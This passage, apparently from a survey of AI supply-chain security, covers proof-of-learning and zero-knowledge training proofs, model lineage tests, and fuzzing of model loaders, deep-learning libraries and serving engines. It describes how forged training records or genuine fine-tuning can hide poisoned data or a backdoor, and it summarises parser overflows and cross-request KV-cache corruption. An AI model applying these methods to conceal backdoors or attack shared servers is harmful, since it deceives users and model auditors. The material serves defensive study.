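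4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints, and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the recorded examples, and accepts the move if the result is within a distance δ of the later checkpoint.

The rule selects the largest moves to repeat because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints will probably need a big jump somewhere. But a forger can predict which moves nobody will repeat.

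The tolerance δ is needed because an honest repetition on another machine gives slightly different weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) states the condition it has to meet:

ε < δ ≪ d

ε is the error from repeating a stretch of training honestly, and d is how far apart two complete runs end up when their random choices differ. If δ is too small, honest trainers fail the check, and if it is too large, almost anything passes.

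The scheme requires no change to training, but the records are large. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so a hundred take 1.4 terabytes. The trainer must also reveal much of the dataset to the verifier. If training makes ten passes over the data and the verifier repeats a tenth of each, the expected share revealed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Companies that keep their training data secret are unlikely to agree to this.

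### Forged training records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much work as honest training, because running the training procedure backward from the final weights is no easier than running it forward. Later researchers challenged this. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) classifies the possible attacks. A forger can invent the data or the training procedure and run the training forward to get checkpoints, or invent the checkpoints first and then look for data or a procedure that would explain them.

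*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses forged records that use different training examples but end at the same final weights. If such a record passes verification, the model appears to have been trained both with and without certain examples. Someone who trained a model on poisoned data could use such a forgery to hide that data.

The cost of forgery offers little protection here. Jia and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for ownership disputes, in which the forger is a thief who wants to avoid paying for training. A supply-chain attacker may be willing to pay, and can also skip the forgery by training on poisoned data and handing over a genuine record.

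A verifier can supplement the repeated stretches with checks that take less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) recommends retraining a few segments and examining all the others for signs such as unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error on held-out data. These checks make a careless forgery easier to catch, but they don't reduce the δ available to a forger.

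### Making different machines agree

If two machines could repeat a training step exactly, δ could be zero. The obstacle is again the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which also varies between GPU designs. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a library that rewrites common operations to use the same order on any hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its method replicated training runs between every pair of three NVIDIA GPU models.

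Besides controlling the arithmetic, the trainer and the auditor have to start their random number generators from the same value, called a seed, because training uses random numbers to set the first weights and shuffle the data. Even with the same seed, one older GPU produced the same numbers as four others only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers.

These methods constrain how the original training runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the GPU's software unchanged and reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The verifier only needs to know which GPU was used. In tests on several GPU designs and number formats, *Hawkeye* exactly reproduced every multiplication of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, but a full training step also includes other operations.

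Someone still has to repeat the computation. Several providers can run the same job, with a referee to settle any disagreement. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is sound if at least one provider is honest, but a single outsider cannot verify the result alone. A successful check shows that the recorded procedure, applied to the recorded data, produces the recorded weights, at least for the parts that someone repeated.

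### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs or having anyone repeat it. The trainer first publishes *commitments* to the weights and data, which are short values that, like digests, prevent later substitution. The trainer then rewrites the training step as a set of equations in whole numbers and proves that the committed values satisfy them.

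Most of these equations contain very long sums, because each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of products. A method called *sumcheck* lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For example, the trainer might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The trainer adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x free, and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
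2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 23. The trainer now has to justify 23, and sends h(y) = f(4, y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and checks that h(5) = 43 equals f(4, 5), which is also 43.

A trainer who claimed 12 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real proofs choose the verifier's random point from an enormous range of numbers, so the false g almost certainly gives a wrong value at that point. The trainer then has to defend that value in the next step, and the last check exposes it. Each step halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 steps. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

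Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers LoRA and reports shorter times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its system with earlier ones, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove ordinary training steps on small image classifiers. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

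| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | one training step | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds |
| zkLoRA | one LoRA step | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one LoRA step | not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | one evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

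The largest language model in the table has 13 billion weights, and the training proofs at that size cover only LoRA. For training that changes every weight, the largest systems that Liao and colleagues survey handle tens of millions of weights. Xia and colleagues say a LoRA proof takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. When they ran zkLoRA on a 13-billion-weight model with a longer text, one step took 327 seconds and did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so this test is not fully independent.

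At 249 seconds a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days, although the training would take less than an hour. Liao and colleagues also needed up to 554 seconds to compute the commitments before proving anything. The verifier needed less than four seconds per step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of many steps into one, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second.

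Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each training step by having the trainer prove only how well the finished model predicts some test texts. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The 131 seconds are a total for the main operations, which the authors measured separately on artificial inputs. A stolen model could pass this audit, and so could a model with a backdoor that the test texts did not trigger. The authors warn against reading the result as a guarantee of a model's "safety, provenance, or fitness for a particular use".

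A valid proof of training is better evidence than rerunning a few segments of training, since it covers every operation in the steps it describes and leaves no margin of error for a forger to exploit. It proves that the trainer carried out the stated procedure on the committed data. But the data may be poisoned, and the verifier cannot check because the proof hides the data. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning also takes the original model as given, and that model may contain a backdoor.

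### Testing whether one model descends from another

Re-derivation and proofs of training both need information from whoever made the model, and often there is very little. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the license and reuse-method entries on Hugging Face were empty. They trained a program to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags, and it identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. Uploaders can edit both the file and the tags, so the program is more useful for filling in careless omissions than for detecting fraud.

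A *lineage test* compares the models themselves. The natural null hypothesis is that the two models have separate origins. The tester scores their similarity and rejects the hypothesis if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is how often unrelated models pass the test, and the false negative rate is how often real descendants fail it. Even a low false positive rate can produce many errors when a model is compared with many others. If one unrelated model in a thousand passed, comparing a base model with three million public models would produce about 3,000 false relatives.

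A black-box test uses only a model's outputs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IPGuard, an earlier test of this kind for classifiers. IPGuard finds inputs close to the boundary where the original model switches from one answer to another, because any two competent classifiers will agree on an obvious picture of a cat, whether or not they are related. Its score is the percentage of these boundary inputs on which the suspect model gives the same answer as the original, and it treats a match on most of them as a sign of copying.

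Fine-tuning can hide a real descendant by moving the model's decision boundary. Shang and colleagues mention a later method that measures the distance from typical training examples to the boundary. It still works after some fine-tuning that defeats IPGuard, but fails if the boundary does not recover. Language models are also harder to check because they can answer the same question differently each time.

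A white-box test also uses the weights. Shang and colleagues start from the idea that fine-tuning leaves a traceable difference between parent and child. They take the parent's weights θ_P, the suspected child's weights θ_C and the random weights θ₀ from which the parent started, and construct a third model with weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This third model is supposed to capture what the child lost or changed. The tester runs chosen inputs through all three models and converts their responses into lists of numbers. If the child came from the parent, the child's list and the third model's list should add up to roughly the parent's. The score measures how close the sum is to the parent's list, and the tester accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold T.

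The authors report that the test withstands fine-tuning and pruning, which removes less important weights. Their theorem makes a match a necessary condition of descent, so a true child should pass, but an unrelated model might pass too. The threshold has to exclude unrelated models, and how well it does so depends on which ones the tester used to set it.

In *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025) compare models by fingerprint rather than by subtracting weights, since models of different designs have tensors of different shapes. They feed random disturbances into each layer and calculate how sensitive the layer's output is to its weights. Averages and similar summaries of these sensitivities serve as the model's fingerprint. On 58 models from five families, the method assigned 94% to the right family.

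This accuracy does not measure how often the method would be wrong about whether one model descends from another. The method assigns every model to the nearest known family, so a model from a sixth family would also get one of the five labels. Even a correct family label does not show that one particular model is the parent of another.

Distillation is probably harder to detect with white-box tests than fine-tuning or pruning. It trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one, so the new model does not have to inherit any weights. If the new model is also smaller, θ_P − θ_C cannot be computed. A black-box test might still detect the resemblance, since imitation copies behavior, but it could not show whether the weights came from the original.

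A developer can make a model's descendants easier to recognize by watermarking the model before release. In *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), each contributor uses a secret key to choose groups of weights and adjusts them slightly so that each group encodes one bit. *LineageMark* reports that these marks survive further fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, and that several contributors can mark the same model in turn. The method cannot help with models released without a mark.

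A model that passes a lineage test probably descends from the claimed ancestor. The test could therefore expose a model that merely borrows a famous model's name and description. However, if an attacker downloads the famous model and fine-tunes a backdoor into it, the result is a genuine descendant, and it will pass more reliably the better the test withstands fine-tuning.

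## Fuzzing the code that loads, runs and serves models

A component with a complete and accurate provenance record can still contain mistakes its makers never noticed. Fuzzing can find some of these mistakes. Early fuzzers fed programs random data. Most current ones also track *coverage*, which is how much of the program the tests have run, and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code.

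### The coverage-guided loop

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, so it needs a *harness*, a short program that connects it to the code under test. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, give the harness three tasks: it turns the bytes into whatever the target expects, calls the target, and checks the result. The rule for that check, which decides whether an output or behavior is a failure, is the *oracle*. The simplest oracle treats a crash as a failure and everything else as a success. Once the harness is ready, the fuzzer repeats a short cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

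1. Seed. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. Mutate. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and makes altered copies by flipping bits, changing numbers, or inserting and deleting bytes.
3. Run. It runs the target on each copy under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Without the checker, the program might carry on as if nothing had happened.
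4. Keep. If a copy reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. It discards the others.
5. Reduce and report. When a copy causes a failure, the fuzzer removes bytes for as long as the failure persists, groups failures that look alike, and reports the shortest input.

Suppose a model file begins with the letters GGUF, followed by one byte giving the length of the model's name, and then the name. The loader adds 16 to the length for bookkeeping, reserves that many bytes, and copies the name into them. It computes the sum in a single byte, whose maximum value is 255, so 256 wraps around to 0. (Real files use much longer length fields, but sums in them wrap around in the same way.) The seed is a valid file with a five-letter name, for which the loader reserves 21 bytes.

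Most mutations reach no new code. A copy that begins GGUX fails the first check, and after one such rejection, similar copies add no coverage. Then one mutation changes the length from 5 to 250. The loader computes 250 + 16 = 266, which wraps around to 10, so it reserves ten bytes. It tries to copy 250 bytes, but only five are left in the file, so nothing overflows and the loader exits with an error about a short file. The fuzzer has not reached that error branch before, so it keeps the copy. A later mutation inserts 20 more bytes. The loader now copies 25 bytes into a space for ten, and the memory checker stops it at the eleventh. The fuzzer trims the name to eleven bytes, the shortest that still fails. Without coverage, the fuzzer would have had to make both changes at once.

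### Model file parsers

*CVE-2026-27940* (2026), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes much the same mistake in llama.cpp's GGUF loader. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.) A sum wrapped around, so the loader reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. The developers had fixed a similar overflow in the same source file in July 2025 (OSV's *CVE-2025-53630*, 2025), but they missed some places. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow* (2026) describes another overflow. Carefully chosen tensor dimensions made the program calculate a size of about 4 megabytes for a tensor that would need exabytes, and an attacker could potentially use the resulting overflow to run code.

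A false length can also make a program read too much. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the model-running server made by the model site Ollama accepted GGUF files whose tensors were listed as extending past the end of the file. When the server quantized such a file, it read past the file's data into its own memory and wrote what it found into the new model. This could include access keys and other users' conversations, and the attacker could then make the server upload the new model to a site they chose. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a very similar leak, possibly the same flaw, under another number.

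*Security Advisory* (2026), an unnamed sender's message to the public oss-security mailing list in May, alleges six further flaws in the GGUF code. The sender read the code rather than fuzzing it. One alleged flaw is that the Python reader doesn't check for tensors with more than four dimensions, which the C++ loader rejects.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, fuzzed the GGUF loading code for 24 hours with AFL++, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. In more than 12 million runs, they saw no crashes, no memory errors and no malformed files that loaded. They also changed tensor dimensions, offsets, sizes and header fields in valid files by hand, keeping the overall format intact, and the loader rejected every altered file.

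According to the paper, this does not make the parser secure, because a finite campaign explores only some of the possible files. The result applies only to the files, software configuration and mutations used. The number of runs also does not show how much of the loader they reached, and estimating the remaining risk takes further statistics. Since llama.cpp's developers had fixed the overflows above by March 2026, a clean result on a later version would not be surprising. A harness that only loads files would also miss the leak in Ollama's server, which read past its buffer only when it went on to quantize the file.

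Any fuzzing campaign goes out of date as the code changes. For example, the fixes for the two llama.cpp overflows published in March 2026 are 322 numbered builds apart. *Continuous fuzzing* services address this by fuzzing each project briefly and often. The largest, Google's OSS-Fuzz, has over 1,000 open-source projects. Each project's developers upload harnesses and build instructions. The service rebuilds the project, normally at least once a day, fuzzes it for about ten minutes, and automatically files a report on each failure, including the range of code changes in which the failure appeared. The report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug.

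*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million of these sessions across 878 projects. The early sessions found many bugs that predated the project's enrollment. Coverage kept growing afterward. Sessions were more likely to find bugs when coverage had changed, even if it had fallen, presumably because a fall often means that developers have added code the saved inputs do not yet reach. An earlier study cited in the paper traced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found to recent code changes. A project that fuzzes its parser only once before a release therefore misses much of the benefit.

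### Deep-learning libraries

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do the arithmetic of training and running models. Their functions mostly take tensors, and random bytes rarely make valid ones. For example, TensorFlow's Conv2D, which applies a filter to images, needs a four-dimensional input in one of six number types and a four-dimensional filter whose shape fits the input. It also needs a list of four step sizes, the first and last of which must be 1. If an argument breaks any of these rules, the function rejects it before doing any arithmetic, so the arithmetic goes untested.

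Qin and colleagues built a tool, FlashFuzz, whose harnesses turn almost any bytes into valid arguments. Its harness for PyTorch's fmod, a function that computes remainders, reads the bytes in this order:

1. The first byte is 19 and selects the number type. There are 12 types, so the harness divides by 12 and uses the remainder, 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
2. The second byte is 10 and sets the number of dimensions. Dividing by 4 leaves 2.
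3. The next eight bytes give the two sizes, which the harness keeps below 16 in the same way. Here they are 3 and 4.
4. The next 48 bytes supply the 12 values, at four bytes each.

If the fuzzer changes the first byte to 20, the remainder becomes 8, the values become 8-bit integers, and the harness reads 12 bytes instead of 48. If the fuzzer changes the second byte to 11, the tensor gains a third dimension. Both changes still produce a valid tensor. For Conv2D, the harness also fills in the two fixed step sizes and copies the input's channel count into the filter's shape.

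FlashFuzz flags a possible bug when the code crashes or when a CPU and a GPU give different results for the same calculation. Correct code can round differently on each, so the comparison allows a relative difference of 1% and an absolute difference of 0.001.

The researchers ran FlashFuzz for eight hours per function and reported 47 problems. One was a duplicate, and PyTorch's developers rejected four because the documentation allowed the behavior or because they considered the difference between processors acceptable. The other 42 were new bugs, and by publication the developers had confirmed 41 and fixed eight. Fourteen were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU, and most of the rest were crashes.

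One of the 42 made PyTorch use up memory and hang, rather than causing a crash or a disagreement. FlashFuzz asked PyTorch for every combination of ten items from a list of 11, with repeats allowed. There are only 184,756 such combinations, but PyTorch tried to build all 11¹⁰ ordered sequences, about 26 billion, before discarding the surplus.

Other tools mutate whole models and compare how different libraries run them. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these tools often create invalid models, which fail for reasons unrelated to the library. Developers had ignored most of the defects that earlier tools reported, often because the tests were too unlike real use. In their own tests, Mu and colleagues found 39 defects, of which developers confirmed 31 and fixed eight. A count of new bugs is therefore a poor measure of how much safer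 a library has become.

A *silent bug* produces a wrong result without any sign of trouble. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, a tool built to find such bugs. Some can be caught by comparing execution modes, since PyTorch should give the same answer whether it runs operations one by one or compiles the program first. But such comparisons account for only two of the 31 silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch, and comparing CPU with GPU results accounts for one more. The others needed an oracle specific to the function being tested.

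TransFuzz takes its oracles from old bug reports. A language model reads a report and its fix, and extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the check that revealed it. TransFuzz then looks for other functions that do a similar job, and the model rewrites the test and the check for each one. One report described a function that determines whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a certain number format. On a machine with no GPU, the function raised an error instead of returning false. TransFuzz moved the test to the matching function for Intel hardware and found a wrong result there too.

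The borrowed check may not suit the new function. A test that a × b equals b × a is right for multiplication but wrong for remainders, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. TransFuzz therefore has a language model review every failure. An earlier method simply asked the model whether a failure was a real bug. Only 31% of the failures it labeled real bugs were real, barely better than the 28% among all failures in the sample. The final version makes the model compare each failure with the original report, step by step.

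Besides the 31 silent bugs, TransFuzz found 48 crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore, for a total of 79. Twelve bugs received CVE numbers, 11 of them for crashes. Twenty-three of the silent bugs had been in PyTorch for over three years. The total is a count of affected functions, though, and a single report to MindSpore covers 17 of them, so there may be far fewer than 79 separate mistakes.

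### Serving engines

A serving engine works on many users' requests at once, and some of its bugs appear only when certain requests overlap. To save time, the engine processes requests in batches. It also stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a *KV cache*, so that a later request beginning with the same text can reuse them. If the engine reuses the wrong results, one user's request can corrupt another's answer.

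*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for these systems. Its input is a *trace*, a timed list of events in which clients send requests, cancel them, wait or disconnect. GRIEF mutates a trace by shifting the times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it may join a part that fills the cache to a part that puts the engine under heavy load. It chooses which traces to keep using signals such as response times and cache activity instead of code coverage. Every request is valid on its own, so an ordinary customer of a shared server could send it.

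The oracle has to recognize a wrong answer although nobody has specified the right one. GRIEF keeps the wording of a prompt fixed while it varies the timing, so a different answer must come from the engine. But the difference may be harmless. As in training and quantization, tiny rounding differences depend on the order of the arithmetic, and if two next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide between them. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious trace under controlled conditions:

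1. If the replayed output matches the original, GRIEF drops the case.
2. Otherwise it finds the first position p where the original token y and the replayed token y′ differ.
3. It calculates Δ = L(y′) − L(y), where L is the logarithm of the probability that the replay gave to a token at position p.
4. If y is among the replay's likeliest tokens and Δ is below a tolerance ε, GRIEF treats the difference as noise. Otherwise it counts the failure as real.

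Suppose ε is 0.1. If the replay gave y′ a probability of 0.41 and y a probability of 0.40, Δ is about 0.02, which is noise. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.1, and rounding cannot explain the original answer. The rule will miss real corruption that only changes the outcome of a near-tie, but it keeps false reports down.

They ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and on SGLang, another open-source engine. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten and two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown by class adds up to only 13:

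| Class of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken separation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Slowdown of other users' requests | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The breakdown leaves out two of the 15, but it and the text both list ten confirmed cases, so that number is safer to rely on.

One of the confirmed bugs corrupted the KV cache. In a test on school mathematics problems, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits, and it always answered 87 when its request ran alone. When an attacker's request ran alongside in a certain pattern, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent prose. The attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. Three different attack prompts produced identical corrupted output, so the corruption depended on the timing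 and the state of the cache rather than the attacker's words.

In another case, on vLLM, a single client repeated one valid request, never with more than one in progress. Before this, other users got the first token of an answer after a median of 12 milliseconds. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests got a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds, and the server reported no error. GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash occurred only with a combination of a crowded cache, prompts of mixed lengths, and a burst of requests for different sets of LoRA weights, each of which SGLang handled without trouble on its own.

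### Bugs without a crash, and features that are not bugs

A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have found the SGLang bug but missed the corrupted arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 35% of the bugs in inference engines had symptoms other than a crash. Ollama's memory leak may not crash the server either, though a memory checker could catch the faulty read if the fuzzer reached it.

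In the same study as their clean fuzzing campaign, Ibrahim and colleagues found another llama.cpp flaw, which let a logged-in client restore another client's conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts. The server never checked whose conversation it was, but it read only memory it was entitled to read, so no memory checker would catch the flaw. To find it by fuzzing, a tester would first have to think of the rule that no client may receive another's text, then run two clients with an oracle that fails whenever the rule is broken.

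Fuzzing can miss dangerous behavior that the software allows by design. The fake Llama model that JFrog found relied on an optional feature, needed by some models, that lets the loader run code shipped with a model. A fuzzer would record a successful load, with no crash or memory error. A tester could add a check that flags any load that starts another program, but the developers would probably close the report as intended behavior.

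The Mir2k files also loaded and ran correctly, so a fuzzer would have found nothing to report. Users have to switch such features off or be careful about whose models they load.

### AI-written harnesses and bug-finding agents

Writing harnesses used to take skilled human work. Shirai and colleagues cite a survey of fuzzing experts which concluded that the difficulty of setting up a fuzzer keeps ordinary developers from using one. For FlashFuzz, a language model wrote the harnesses from each function's documentation, a template and a set of helper routines, and tried again when one did not compile. This produced working harnesses for 1,151 of the 1,576 PyTorch functions that Qin and colleagues considered suitable, and for 662 of 1,452 in TensorFlow. Without the documentation, the share of valid PyTorch inputs fell from 65% to 34% in a test on 100 functions.

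Having a language model write a harness once takes much less computation than having it write every input, as the earlier tool TitanFuzz does. On the PyTorch functions that both tools support, with ten minutes for each, TitanFuzz produced about 207,000 inputs and found one crash, while FlashFuzz produced 244 million and found 17. The gap was smaller on TensorFlow, where FlashFuzz found 25 crashes and TitanFuzz found 13. TitanFuzz was using a fairly small language model.

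Unlike fuzzers, bug-finding agents read the source code, guess what might be wrong, and write a test to confirm it. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Google's agent BigSleep with its fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Only a quarter of the bugs overlapped, although in separate experiments it was about 60%. Either way, each tool finds many bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. V8 has a specialized fuzzer and a mature testing setup. Serving engines are newer and have been tested less, so agents may find proportionally more bugs in them.

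Very large searches for flaws are now affordable. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents using an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 different flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a working exploit for each, at about $1,280 per flaw. An attacker with a similar model could search llama.cpp or vLLM in the same way, so their developers have a reason to do it first.

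Agents can also find some bugs for which nobody has written an oracle, because they can often work out from the code what it is supposed to do. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on 21 known logic bugs in a database, an image decoder and two compression programs. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code and none by fuzzing. When the researchers told it which rule each program broke, code review found 20, but fuzzing still found only one. Evidently, the fuzzer needed to produce the rare input that broke the rule, as well as have a correct oracle. Newer models are much better at reviewing source code without being told the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs this way, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

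## Fuzzing a model's own behavior

A bug-free serving engine will still return its model's wrong answers. Testers can search for these answers by fuzzing the model itself with generated images or text instead of malformed files, but they need a new measure of coverage and a new oracle.

Code coverage doesn't help in testing a neural network because nearly every input runs the same instructions on different numbers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed this on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's Python code. Watching for crashes doesn't work either, because a model that mistakes a face for a car keeps running normally. To catch the mistake, the tester needs to know the right answer, which is often unknown for a newly generated input. Labeling every test by hand is slow and expensive.

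### Testing without a known answer

*Metamorphic testing* replaces the right answer with a rule about how the answer should respond to a change in the input. Rewording a question should leave the answer alone, while adding "not" to a statement should usually change it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as

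R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the model, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the altered one. If the two inputs are related in the stated way, the two outputs must be as well.

In one test, GPT-4 read a description of a man playing and had to decide whether it followed that he was performing. It answered "neutral", which is correct, because he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the conclusion did follow. The two versions meant the same thing, so at least one answer had to be wrong, and the test could report a failure without identifying which one.

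*Differential testing* gives the same input to several models built for the same task and looks for disagreements. DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, searches for inputs that cause them:

1. It takes a seed input that all the models put in the same class, c, and picks one model, j, to mislead.
2. It picks a neuron, n, that no test has activated yet. (A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, each of which outputs a number.)
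3. It calculates how to change the input x so as to raise the score below, and takes a small step in that direction. It allows only realistic changes, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until model j disagrees with the others, and saves that input.

score(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, f_n(x) is the output of neuron n, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. Suppose two models look at a picture of a red car, λ₁ is 1, and we ignore the neuron term. The models give "car" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, so the score is 0.05. After the picture is darkened, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.30, so the score rises to 0.55, and the second model now classifies the car as a face. In one real case, a driving network correctly steered left on one photograph but steered right,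 into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. It also struggles with nearly identical models. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on data that differed by one example, DeepXplore found no disagreement between them in 1,000 steps. This is a drawback when comparing a quantized model with its original, although the two are otherwise an ideal pair.

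The method can also help trace bad training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were mislabeled as 1. They generated inputs on which the two classifiers disagreed, then searched for the most similar training images, which identified 95.6% of the mislabeled ones. A user who downloads a suspicious model will rarely have its training data or a version trained on clean data to compare it with.

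### Neuron coverage

As a replacement for code coverage, Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. For a set of neurons N, a set of tests T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in the paper requires every x to activate the neuron, but the experiments count a neuron that any one input activates.)

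Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0, so coverage at that threshold is 67%, but only one has an output above 0.75, so coverage there is 17%. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all of the code in Pei and colleagues' networks activated at most about a third of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier.

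*TensorFuzz* (2018) was, as far as its developers knew, the first work to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. It keeps an input if the network's internal activity differs enough from anything seen before. Among other uses, it can find inputs on which a network and its quantized copy disagree. DeepHunter (2019) mutates images in ways meant to preserve their meaning and can use any of several coverage measures to choose which to keep.

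All of these tools rely on the assumption that tests with higher coverage are better. DeepXplore's own results only modestly supported this. In three runs on handwritten digits, rewarding coverage made the failing images more varied, but DeepXplore found 10 to 14% fewer of them.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption on eight networks and three image datasets. They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two standard attacks that generate adversarial examples. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They calculated how neuron coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the model, with how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and with how evenly the model's predictions were spread over the possible answers. Each row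 of the table covers 64 correlations, and "strong" means at least 0.7.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Evenly spread predictions | 3 | 21 |

As the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this drop is expected because requiring an attack to activate idle neurons as well limits how it can mislead the model, but any tester who makes coverage a goal faces the same trade-off.

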